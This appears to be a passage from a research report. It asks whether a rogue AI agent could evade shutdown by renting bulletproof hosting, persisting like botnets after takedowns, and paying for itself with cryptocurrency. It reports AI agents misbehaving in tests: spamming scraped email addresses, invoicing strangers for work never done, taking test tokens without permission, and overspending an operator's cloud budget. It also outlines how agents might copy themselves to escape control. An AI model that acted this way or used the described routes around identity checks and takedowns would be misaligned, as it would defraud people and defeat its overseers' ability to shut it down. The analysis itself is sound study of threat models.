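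McColo briefly found another route to the internet, and the infected computers began sending spam again. Telia, a large network operator, cancelled that route within hours. Symantec, a security company, later reported that spam had still returned to its previous volume, according to eWeek's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*. The disconnection had permanently shut McColo down, but the spammers could move to other hosts.

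Police can also raid the building where a host keeps its servers. CyberBunker kept its servers in a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. The bunker was hard to break into, but the equipment was in one place, in a country where police could get a warrant. They raided it in September 2019, and a German court convicted eight people in 2021. A raid would achieve much less against a host like MaxiDed, whose servers were in the data centres of hundreds of companies. To stop MaxiDed, police targeted its shop and the people running it.

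### The sanctions of 2025

When police cannot reach the operators, governments can sanction the host, which freezes any assets under their jurisdiction and bars their citizens and companies from doing business with it. Governments sanctioned four well-known hosts in 2025.

| Host | Sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | February: US, UK, Australia | Dutch police seized 127 servers that week. A month later, the host was refusing new orders but still serving existing customers. |
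| Stark Industries | May: EU | Another company took over its servers. Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers a year later. |
| Aeza | July: US | Its leaders rebranded the business. In November, the US also sanctioned a new company linked to it. |
| Media Land | November: US, UK and, in part, Australia | Its service was still fully operational in April 2026. |

Zservers lost the most in the first few weeks, and was the only one of the four to lose servers at the same time. Its website stayed online, and one forum user predicted that it would return under a new name. Another user wrote that Zservers had never been bulletproof, only a reseller that a larger data centre could shut down at any time. Leaked screenshots supported this description, since they appeared to show a Zservers operator managing servers rented from several legitimate companies.

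The owners of Stark Industries learned of the EU's plans from news reports about 12 days in advance, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*. They changed the name and transferred the business to a Dutch company, and the same physical servers kept running. KrebsOnSecurity described the transfer in September 2025, but the new company kept operating until the following May. Investigators then arrested two men, searched three business premises and two data centres, and seized the servers, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*.

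The sanctions against Stark didn't disconnect its servers, and they seemed to fail in their first year. But they made it a crime in the Netherlands to keep supplying the company. The two men came under suspicion of breaking Dutch sanctions law by making resources available to sanctioned businesses, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*.

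Aeza responded similarly. The Dallas Express, reporting on the November sanctions, says that Aeza's leaders had begun rebranding to separate the business from its blacklisted infrastructure. Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider* adds that they had set up a company in Britain after July. The US sanctioned that company too, within about four months at most, which suggests that changing its name gains a host some time but has to be repeated. The Qurium Media Foundation, which investigates online attacks, also concluded in *Sanctioned, Still Connected* that Aeza's suppliers had kept it running.

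### The arrest behind Media Land's troubles

Media Land shows how long a host can survive after investigators identify its operator. Intel 471 says it has known the operator's real name since 2017. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) published clues to his identity and wrote that he had been in the business for at least a decade. A US grand jury indicted him and two colleagues in December 2024, and the charges stayed secret for 19 months.

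U.S. prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russian nationals on 14 July 2026, after what the Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes* calls a seven-year investigation. They allege that criminals using Media Land and a related company targeted 42 victims in 21 states and caused more than $62 million in losses. The US also offered up to $10 million for information about links between the defendants and foreign governments. The defendants are in Russia, and none of the allegations has come to trial.

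By then, the operator was already facing a criminal case in Russia. In late April, a customer complained on a criminal forum that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned the operator. Intel 471 found a Russian court record of 30 April about his appeal against house arrest. The case concerned financial fraud and illegal trade in payment instruments, so the house arrest was apparently not for hosting foreign cybercriminals.

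Even then, much of the system carried on without him. In April, when the service was fully operational, Intel 471 was tracking 2,240 of his customers' domain names. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still led to machines Intel 471 recognised as his. Its figure of about 80% remaining in place counts only the domains still active in June. Of April's total, about 52% were still on the old machines, 13% had moved elsewhere and 36% were inactive. Some of the inactive domains would have disappeared anyway, because criminals often abandon domain names after a few weeks.

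Nobody outside the operation knows why the servers kept working. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been running them, or that the customers' services may have continued on the existing settings. Some customers moved to large, legitimate companies, where they were more likely to be detected. The authorities had removed the operator without seizing his servers, and the rest of the operation was still running two months later.

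### The seizure of Virtualine's domain

The US Department of Justice took the opposite approach with Virtualine. On 27 October 2026, it announced that the FBI had seized the domain name of the website where customers found the service and replaced the site with a notice. The department did not identify the operators or announce criminal charges, according to Martin (2026) in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

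Virtualine lost its sales website and the name it had built up on the forums. It may also have lost most of its servers, as CNews reported, but the department announced only the seizure of the domain. Prosecutors said that a site with images of child abuse was still online on Virtualine's servers at the time of the announcement. TRM Labs warned that a seized domain does not prove that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers. It expects the record of cryptocurrency payments to be useful for longer, since investigators can use it to see where the money goes next.

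### Fewer hosts or more expensive ones?

Intel 471 reviewed the year to July 2026 and concluded that the pressure had broken up the market without shrinking it. A few veteran operators used to dominate. As they fell or withdrew, former resellers and newer businesses took their customers. One established host stopped advertising and now seems to accept only private customers, though Intel 471 could not confirm that the police actions caused this.

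Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* that the campaign was forcing criminals "to work harder, take greater risks, and lose the anonymity they depend on." On this view, a takedown can succeed even if customers find another host, because every move takes time and money.

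MaxiDed's accounts give this argument some support. A 9% increase in its costs would have eliminated the surplus. Without the unpaid bills from the file-sharing service, it would have taken an increase of about 25%. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that raising costs was one of the few realistic ways to pressure such a business. They suggest that even a believable threat of prosecution might help, because the operators would have to spend more on hiding.

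But a host can pass some of its costs on to customers, many of whom could afford to pay. A physical server that allowed abuse cost about $50 a month extra, while the average loss per victim in the Media Land case was almost $1.5 million. Higher prices might deter small fraudsters but would hardly matter to a successful ransomware group.

Both views could be correct. A market of small, inexperienced hosts may serve as many criminals as before, but serve them worse. Intel 471 expects the newcomers to be less resilient and make more mistakes that investigators can use. Showing that disruption makes hosting more expensive or less reliable would require comparing prices and outages before and after the crackdown, and neither the FBI nor Intel 471 has published such a comparison.

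### What an AI customer would change

All of these hosts depended on people to answer customers, deal with suppliers and collect the money, and those people can be identified and their habits studied. Intel 471 recounts how Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, studied the routines of Zservers' administrators. When a group of them went out for the evening, the agency deleted 520 gigabytes of stolen health records from the host's servers.

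The hosts also depend on their reputations. Customers cannot sue a criminal service that fails, so they rely on forum reviews and bans instead of contracts. Some of Media Land's customers talked about leaving after the outage, even though much of the infrastructure still worked.

No AI agent is publicly known to have rented from a bulletproof host, but one would probably not stand out from other customers. The bulletproof host MaxiDed sold servers through a website to thousands of people, who paid in advance and could make arrangements by live chat. An agent with money could presumably have rented a server the same way.

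A rogue agent's presence would not make a bulletproof host harder to remove. If police arrested the owner or a supplier switched off the server, the agent would lose its machine along with the host's other customers. It might set up a replacement faster than a person could, but it would still have to find and pay another host willing to sell to it.

Judging by MaxiDed's median prices, most of its servers were probably ordinary machines that could run an agent's scaffolding but not a large language model. An agent on one of them would still depend on its developer's servers to run the model, whatever the host had promised, unless it could pay for a much more powerful machine.

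An AI customer could change how much pressure a host faces. Virtualine's behaviour suggests that some operators will ignore almost any complaint while the customer keeps paying, but their own governments are harder for them to ignore. Years of American investigation did not stop Media Land's alleged operator, but a Russian court put him under house arrest. No government has yet had to decide what to do about a host that sheltered an AI system nobody controlled, but those that tolerate crimes against foreigners might be less patient with one, because the system could do damage at home as well.

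## What happened to botnets after they were taken down?

A botnet operator may rent a few command servers from a bulletproof host, but the rest of the botnet runs on other people's devices, which no hosting company can switch off. Police and security companies have been breaking up botnets for years, and their results are the best evidence of how hard it is to remove software that has spread across many machines.

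Reports that a botnet "survived" a takedown can mean three things. The malware may still be on the infected devices, even if nobody can send them commands. The operators may restore the botnet, on the old devices or on new ones. Or they may abandon it and commit their crimes by other means. A measure that works against one of these often has no effect on the others.

### Ways to take down a botnet

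The most direct way to take down a botnet is to seize its command servers, or the domain names that infected devices use to find them. The devices then receive no orders, but the malware stays on them. Operators who still have some working servers may be able to rebuild the rest.

Investigators can also redirect the infected devices to a harmless server called a sinkhole. It sends the devices no commands, but it records the address of each one that contacts it so internet providers can warn the owners. Someone has to keep the sinkhole running for as long as infected devices remain, because criminals could use those devices again if they found a way to reconnect to them.

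With a court's permission, police sometimes remove a botnet's malware from people's devices remotely. They use the botnet's own systems to deliver a file that disables or deletes the malware. This helps owners who would never have read a warning, but it usually leaves any other malware on the device.

Arrests are meant to stop the people who could rebuild the botnet. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told the reporter Sean Lyngaas that success often depends less on seizing equipment than on detaining the main people for a long time. The police can only detain them if they live somewhere the police can reach.

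### Machines that stayed infected

The Conficker worm is the best-studied example of what happens to infected devices after their operators lose control of them. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, about a third of machines still lacked the patch.

Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group, which took over or blocked the domain names that the Conficker worm used to receive commands. Two small mistakes in March 2009 let the operators regain part of the botnet, and they used it to sell fake antivirus software. They then largely abandoned it. The worm continued to spread without them until about the end of 2010, when it was on more than five million computers.

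*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to measure how quickly the infections disappeared in 62 countries. Six years after the working group had neutralised the botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year after its peak. At that rate, the number of infected machines takes about 18 months to halve and five years to fall by 90%.

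Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to warn the owners of infected computers and help them remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that Conficker disappeared faster in those countries. Because so few countries had programmes, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but it should have shown a large one.

Internet providers may have ignored the warnings about Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did contact their customers said some ignored repeated messages and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been slower than average to replace or upgrade their computers.

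A neutralised infection can still be a sign that a machine is open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses recorded for another botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap is uncertain because many internet providers change their customers' addresses, but it was still 6% when researchers compared the records day by day.

The Mozi botnet has lasted in a different way. It is a peer-to-peer botnet, so the routers, video recorders and other small devices it infects exchange instructions with one another instead of relying on a central server. In late 2023, somebody sent out a "kill switch", a file that replaced the malware and stopped its activity. Nobody has established who sent it, though Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities are suspected. Many people described this as a complete takedown.

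Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, close to what other researchers had found in 2019 and 2022. During ten months of observation, no new version of the malware appeared and nobody issued new instructions, so the botnet seems to have had no operators.

Half of the Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the total number of infections stayed steady because the malware kept infecting devices about as fast as it disappeared from others. Old, insecure devices were apparently still coming online. In September 2025, for example, the number of infected sources at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues think the most likely reason is that somebody had connected outdated equipment.

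Mozi shows that software can persist on the internet for years with nobody in charge. But it has only repeated the attacks its creators gave it, the newest of which uses a flaw from 2022. The researchers warn that the creators could revive the botnet, since the infected devices still follow their old instructions.

### GameOver Zeus and TrickBot

GameOver Zeus stole bank login details. In 2014, researchers estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The botnet was peer-to-peer, so seizing a central server would not have been enough. In late May of that year, the US and its partners used court orders to redirect the infected computers to substitute servers. American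 prosecutors charged an alleged administrator who lived in Russia, but did not announce an arrest.

By July, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Internet providers and victims were also removing the malware. The number of infected computers fell 31%, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to the technology news site CRN.

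At the median rate for Conficker, the number of infected computers would have fallen by only about 4% in a month. Their owners had a stronger reason to act against a botnet that had recently been emptying bank accounts. Cleanup may also have been easiest in the first month, because people who respond to warnings tend to do so early.

The criminals did not get the old network back, but they resumed about six weeks after the takedown with almost none of their former devices. On 10 July, Dell SecureWorks (2014) found a modified version of GameOver Zeus in spam emails. It no longer used the peer-to-peer design. Researchers took over one of its domain names, and 177 infected systems contacted that name over the next twelve hours. These were probably only part of the new botnet, which was tiny compared with the old one.

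TrickBot recovered much more fully, even though Microsoft and US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, had both tried to disrupt it. In October 2020, a group of companies took down 94% of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, still counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months. TrickBot was the most common malware on their list in May, June and September 2021. Either the remaining 6% of servers were enough to keep it going or its operators quickly replaced the others.

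### Emotet and Qakbot

Police cleaned up far more thoroughly after Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware, on victims' computers. In January 2021, investigators from eight countries took control of its servers, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors across the European Union. The investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

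The police then replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as part of a routine update. The file cut each computer's connection to Emotet's operators. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. On 25 April, German police used the same update process to remove Emotet itself from the infected devices. HKCERT (2021), Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reports that two people had been under arrest since the January operation.

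Emotet came back in November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that TrickBot began installing a new version on computers it already controlled. The new botnet was small and had not yet started sending spam. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers at the security company AdvIntel, who thought the criminals behind the Conti ransomware had done much to bring Emotet back.

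After Emotet was removed from the old devices, its operators could not simply start using them again. But they still had the software, and their partners still had a working botnet, TrickBot, because its takedown had been incomplete. That botnet gave them the means to undo the much more thorough operation against Emotet.

In August 2023, the FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, including over 200,000 in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through servers it controlled and instructed the infected computers to download a program that removed Qakbot. In *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the U.S. Department of Justice also announced the seizure of about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but no arrests.

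The people behind Qakbot had started a separate campaign of malicious emails at the beginning of August, and they continued it after the takedown. The security company Cisco Talos concluded that the FBI had not affected the equipment used to send the emails. The Qakbot malware itself reappeared on 11 December in a small campaign against hotels and similar businesses, the first Microsoft had seen since the takedown, according to Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector*.

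In 2025, US prosecutors charged a man from Moscow with leading the group behind Qakbot. They allege that he and his accomplices replaced the botnet with other tactics, such as flooding a company with spam and then tricking its employees into granting access to their computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, he organised such attacks as late as January 2025, 17 months after the takedown. The takedown removed the malware and largely ended the botnet, but if the charges are true, it protected people from ransomware less than those results suggest.

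### Operation Endgame

European and North American police now treat takedowns as a continuing campaign. Operation Endgame began in May 2024 with what police called the largest action ever against botnets, which involved millions of infected computers. The operation's website, which carries Europol's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, lists the main phases since then.

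| Date | Targets | Equipment taken down | Action against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several large botnets | Not given | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | New malware and successor groups | About 300 servers, 650 domains | Warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | 1,025 servers | Main VenomRAT suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey and StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains | No arrests announced |

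The second phase targeted groups that had re-emerged after the first, so some criminals needed less than a year to recover. Police also pursued the customers of Smokeloader, a botnet whose operator sold access to infected computers. They found the customers' names in a seized database and detained five people. Seizing records may be more useful in the long run than seizing servers, since criminals can replace a server more easily than change their identity.

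The Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) dates the latest phase to the week of 15 June. (Shadowserver is a nonprofit that helps network operators find infected devices.) The three targets were SocGholish, which used hacked websites to show visitors fake browser updates; StealC, which stole passwords; and Amadey, which installed further malware. Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May.

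In the SocGholish takedown, the authorities cleaned 14,971 websites, many belonging to small businesses such as restaurants and car repair shops. This could reduce new infections, because each website had been exposing its visitors to the malware. But login details for 1.4 million websites had leaked, so the police urged owners to change their passwords. Otherwise, criminals could break into the cleaned websites again.

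Europol says the operation has made it harder for attacks to succeed, spread or recover. That is plausible, but the announcement came within days of the action and includes no measure of recovery. The six months since then is also a short time to judge by, as Emotet took ten months to return.

### Other actions in 2026

The authorities have taken down several other networks this year, besides the four botnets with more than three million devices that they targeted in March. In early July, the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a network that routes its customers' internet traffic through other people's devices to hide the traffic's origin, according to Poireault (2026) in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*.

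On 31 August, police and security companies took down Sality, one of the longest-running botnets. It had operated for 23 years and infected more than 11 million devices, according to Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. By the end, it had shrunk to just over 15,000 infected devices, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*.

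Kapko attributes Sality's long life to its peer-to-peer design. Lack of attention may also have helped, because Europol traces the police work behind the takedown only to 2017, when the botnet was already about 14 years old. In the takedown, the security company CrowdStrike cut the infected devices off from the operator, and it says the operator cannot recover them. Many of the devices still have the malware, and Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find them. Officials have not named the operator, who could presumably start another botnet.

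The most recent action, on 12 November, was against Gootloader, which has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Criminals used it in ransomware attacks that cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million. With a court's permission, the FBI and its partners removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized domain names, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The department does not say that they removed it from the 25,000 computers. Shadowserver helped to identify infected systems and notify their owners, which was slow for Conficker.

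Operators sometimes fight back during a takedown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes an FBI operation to disrupt a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using. The hackers tried to stop the FBI but failed.

### What made the results last?

The five botnets with the best-known aftermaths differ in how much control their operators lost over the infected devices, and in whether police removed the malware.

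| Botnet | Operators' control of the old devices | Remote removal by police | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Mostly lost in 2009 | No | Nothing known |
| GameOver Zeus | All or nearly all lost | No | A small new botnet after about six weeks |
| TrickBot | Kept or quickly regained | No | The most common malware within seven months |
| Emotet | Lost | Yes | A small new botnet after ten months |
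| Qakbot | Lost | Yes | A small campaign after less than four months |

TrickBot's operators lost 94% of their servers but were back at full strength by the following spring, whereas the operators of GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Qakbot had to start again with few devices. Taking down most of a botnet's servers may therefore achieve much less than cutting off all of its devices.

Removing the malware made less difference to whether a botnet returned. Conficker's operators never resumed, although their worm was still on nearly a million machines six years later, while Emotet came back after police had removed it from its victims' computers. Cleaning still protects the owners and prevents the operators from regaining the same devices if the sinkhole fails. It matters more for malware like Mozi that spreads without its operators, but the owners also have to fix or replace the vulnerable devices,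 or the malware will return.

These cases can't settle whether Fokker is right about arrests, because police did not announce at the time of any of them that they had detained the main operators. The two arrests in the Emotet case did not prevent its return. Police arrested several people linked to Conficker in 2011, but by then the operators had lost most of the botnet and infections had begun to fall. Arrests without seizures can also fail, as they did with the bulletproof host Media Land. The authorities ended the advertising fraud 3ve by combining arrests with seizures.

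The public record probably makes takedowns look more successful than they are. Police and companies announce results on the day of the takedown, when the botnet is at its weakest, and seldom publish a count of infected machines a year later. Conficker and Mozi are unusual because researchers kept measuring them long after public interest had faded.

In all the known comebacks, people rebuilt the botnet from outside the infected devices. An isolated copy of Emotet or Qakbot could not find new partners or switch to other tactics. But a copy of a rogue agent might do the rebuilding itself if it survived on a machine that could run its model. Leftover infections would then be much more dangerous than Conficker's, which were mostly harmless after its operators lost control. Devices that held only the agent's scaffolding, however, would be as inactive as a computer with Conficker once they lost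 contact with the model.

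## Could an AI agent pay for its own hosting?

Software on a hijacked machine costs its operator nothing to host, but it can disappear whenever the owner replaces the machine. An agent that rented a server would be safer from this, but only while it kept paying. It would need to obtain money, hold it in a form it could spend, and find a supplier willing to accept it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud suppliers require.

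Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a name to a system that could do all of this. A self-sovereign agent acquires the resources for its own operation, and plans and acts without continuing human participation. Their definition has four conditions:

- the agent works without real-time human oversight;
- it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor;
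- it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- it can change its behaviour when conditions change.

They think such agents could appear soon but accept that none exists yet. This section concerns the second condition, which an agent meets when its expected income at least covers what it spends to run its model, rent servers, use other services, pay transaction fees and retry failed attempts.

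### Earning money

Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved greatly since then. A more lasting problem is that few tests measure both income and costs, so an agent can pass by finishing a job that would have lost it money.

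Two companies have since run tests with real money. Bottleneck Labs published two, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a third, which Andon Labs published in December.

| Test | Models | Money supplied | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, existing phone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | No new revenue |
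| Bottleneck Labs, any business | Seven leading models | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue |
| Andon Labs | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, with five businesses each | $1,000 per business | 77 hours | All 15 businesses lost money |

In the first test, the agent took over an app with 61 users and finished with 66. Its balance fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

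That cost was even more prominent in the second test, in which the seven agents spent about $360 on purchases while their model use cost about $2,800, or roughly $133 a day for each agent. The daily cost was that high even though almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the test. At that rate, an agent paying for its own model would have used up its $300 in a little over two days. An ordinary server is cheap by comparison, even from a bulletproof host such as MaxiDed.

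Cheaper models would make it easier to break even. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about $1 an hour to run one model continuously, or $168 a week. They also cite a man who wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. If both figures are right, an agent could just about have covered the cost of its model that week. But the income figure comes from one person's account of a single week, and the agent's other expenses could easily have used up the difference. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needn't be profitable at everything, or all the time, as long as it finds a narrow line of work that pays.

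Three days is also a short time for a person or an agent to make a new business profitable. Longer trials are scarce. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI-run company with $100 to spend and 60 days to bring in $10,000. On its second day, the company had no revenue and had found a similar AI-run business that still reported none after about 200 days.

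Some agents tried dishonest methods. In the second Bottleneck Labs test, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so the test can't show whether anyone would have paid. In its own test, Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. GPT-6.2 Astra came first there with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but made no sales.

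We can learn little from these results about theft, which could bring in far more than a small business. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that took cryptocurrency without permission, but these were test tokens, which programmers use to try out software and which normally have no value. The agent took them to finish its task, and Claude Mythos 5 had looked for money for the same reason in one of Anthropic's tests.

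### Holding money

An agent can hold money more easily than it can earn it. Any program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the funds in it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its first RepliBench tests that models could already handle cryptocurrency transactions.

Some enthusiasts conclude that a wallet is nearly enough to make an agent independent. *The Agent Economy*, a paper from February 2026, proposes that agents use their income to rent processors and hire other agents, and calls the result "genuinely autonomous agents capable of self-maintenance and scaling." In the same month, a developer known as Sigil announced an AI that "earns its existence", improves itself and copies itself without a human, as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*.

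Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that this was wrong. According to ForkLog, he said such a system would produce "slop" today instead of solving useful problems, and that more powerful versions would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity. He was objecting to the goal, so the exchange didn't settle whether Sigil's agent could support itself.

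The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes how somebody gave it a wallet containing a meme coin, a token whose price depends mostly on publicity. The agent promoted the coin, and its holding rose to more than $1 million.

On paper, that would pay for a great deal of hosting, but Truth Terminal started with some resources, and its wealth depended on people continuing to want the coin. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind earn income only by issuing meme coins, which leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules.

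A wallet also doesn't protect the machine the agent runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy, since the operator can still shut down the model or its servers. It adds that programs can also use ordinary financial systems automatically. Qu and colleagues concede that an agent that earns enough to cover its costs but runs on a single host has the same weakness, because its money is no use if the host shuts it down.

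### How much do agents really spend?

Supporters of an agent economy often point to x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service as part of its request. The payments are usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency token designed to stay worth a fixed amount, in this case one dollar). The payment records are public, so researchers can count the payments, but they can't see directly whether an agent, a simple script or a person made them.

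*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days up to June 2026 on Base, one of the main networks that carry them. About 21% were fictitious, meaning the money returned to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Inflating the count is cheap because intermediaries pay the transaction fees, which totalled only about $356,000.

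Up to $20.3 million could still have been genuine trade, but Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to identifiable services. Among advertised sellers that had received any payment, median lifetime revenue was $3.96.

Later data show the same pattern of many tiny payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total. That averages about 5 cents per payment and less than $8 per seller, including any fictitious trade.

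Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the cryptocurrency tracing company TRM Labs. He began with $52.7 million in payments since May 2025 and removed those that did not look like trade, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers whose small purchases varied, assuming that a script would tend to pay the same price repeatedly. Of the remaining value, 0.6% (roughly $150,000) passed his strict test and 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) passed his lenient one.

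Hodge estimates that the agents currently spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His method could miss an agent that buys only one service, and none of these studies covers agents that pay by card or through other systems. Even $11,000 a month would run fewer than three of the Bottleneck Labs agents, which cost $133 a day each.

### Finding a supplier that will accept it

Banks and many cloud companies check who their customers are. In AISI's first RepliBench tests, seven leading models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites and choosing suitable servers. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they completely failed the identity check test, and AISI concluded that they would face major barriers to using traditional finance without human help.

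The evidence that identity checks are an obstacle is getting old. Bengio and colleagues present results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were no longer leading models when the report appeared. The AI Security Institute later reported higher overall scores on RepliBench but gave no separate result for identity checks. The business tests of 2026 don't show whether agents can pass these checks, because people supplied the accounts. Andon Labs, for instance, gave each business an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take customers' payments.

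Even a more capable AI system may not pass a bank's identity check, since it has no legal identity. According to the log of Running Unattended, a human set up its accounts because they involved "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". A more capable model might try to deceive the bank, but its success would depend on the quality of the check as well as its own ability.

An agent can easily rent computing power once a person has opened the account. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May an agent assigned to scan a small network run by hobbyists rented five large servers from Amazon. It ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Its operator asked the hobbyists for donations, and Amazon reduced the bill to $1,894. The agent spent its operator's money, and the operator or Amazon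 could have closed the account at any time.

New payment products for agents mostly keep a person in control of the money. In August 2026, the internet company Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. A person controls the main wallet and puts a limited sum into a separate one for the agent. 凤凰网's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), a Chinese news article, compares the agent's wallet to a supplementary card for pocket money. A rogue agent could spend what was left in its wallet, but it would need the owner to refill it.

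Other companies refuse agents altogether. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could already pay in cryptocurrency, and it describes the unsolved problem as identifying whom an agent works for. Public registries of agents don't yet solve this problem. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities in August, but Hodge points out that nobody verifies the owners' claims and that most participants don't declare an owner.

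Qu and colleagues respond that some suppliers of models and computing already accept cryptocurrency, and that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. They are probably right, and criminal hosts such as Virtualine have taken payment in cryptocurrency. But a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency may still require customers to identify themselves, and it can refuse an agent's next payment even after taking the first.

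### Cutting off the money

Criminals have had similar difficulties with payment. Levchenko and colleagues (*Click Trajectories*, 2011) bought goods advertised in spam emails to find out which banks processed the card payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software. The researchers argued that banks were a better target than websites or servers, because sellers could replace a server cheaply but had few other banks they could use.

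An agent that sold things to the public would face the same problem if its customers paid by card. One that earned and spent only cryptocurrency would not need a bank, so the 2011 result applies less to it. Governments have instead put pressure on the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

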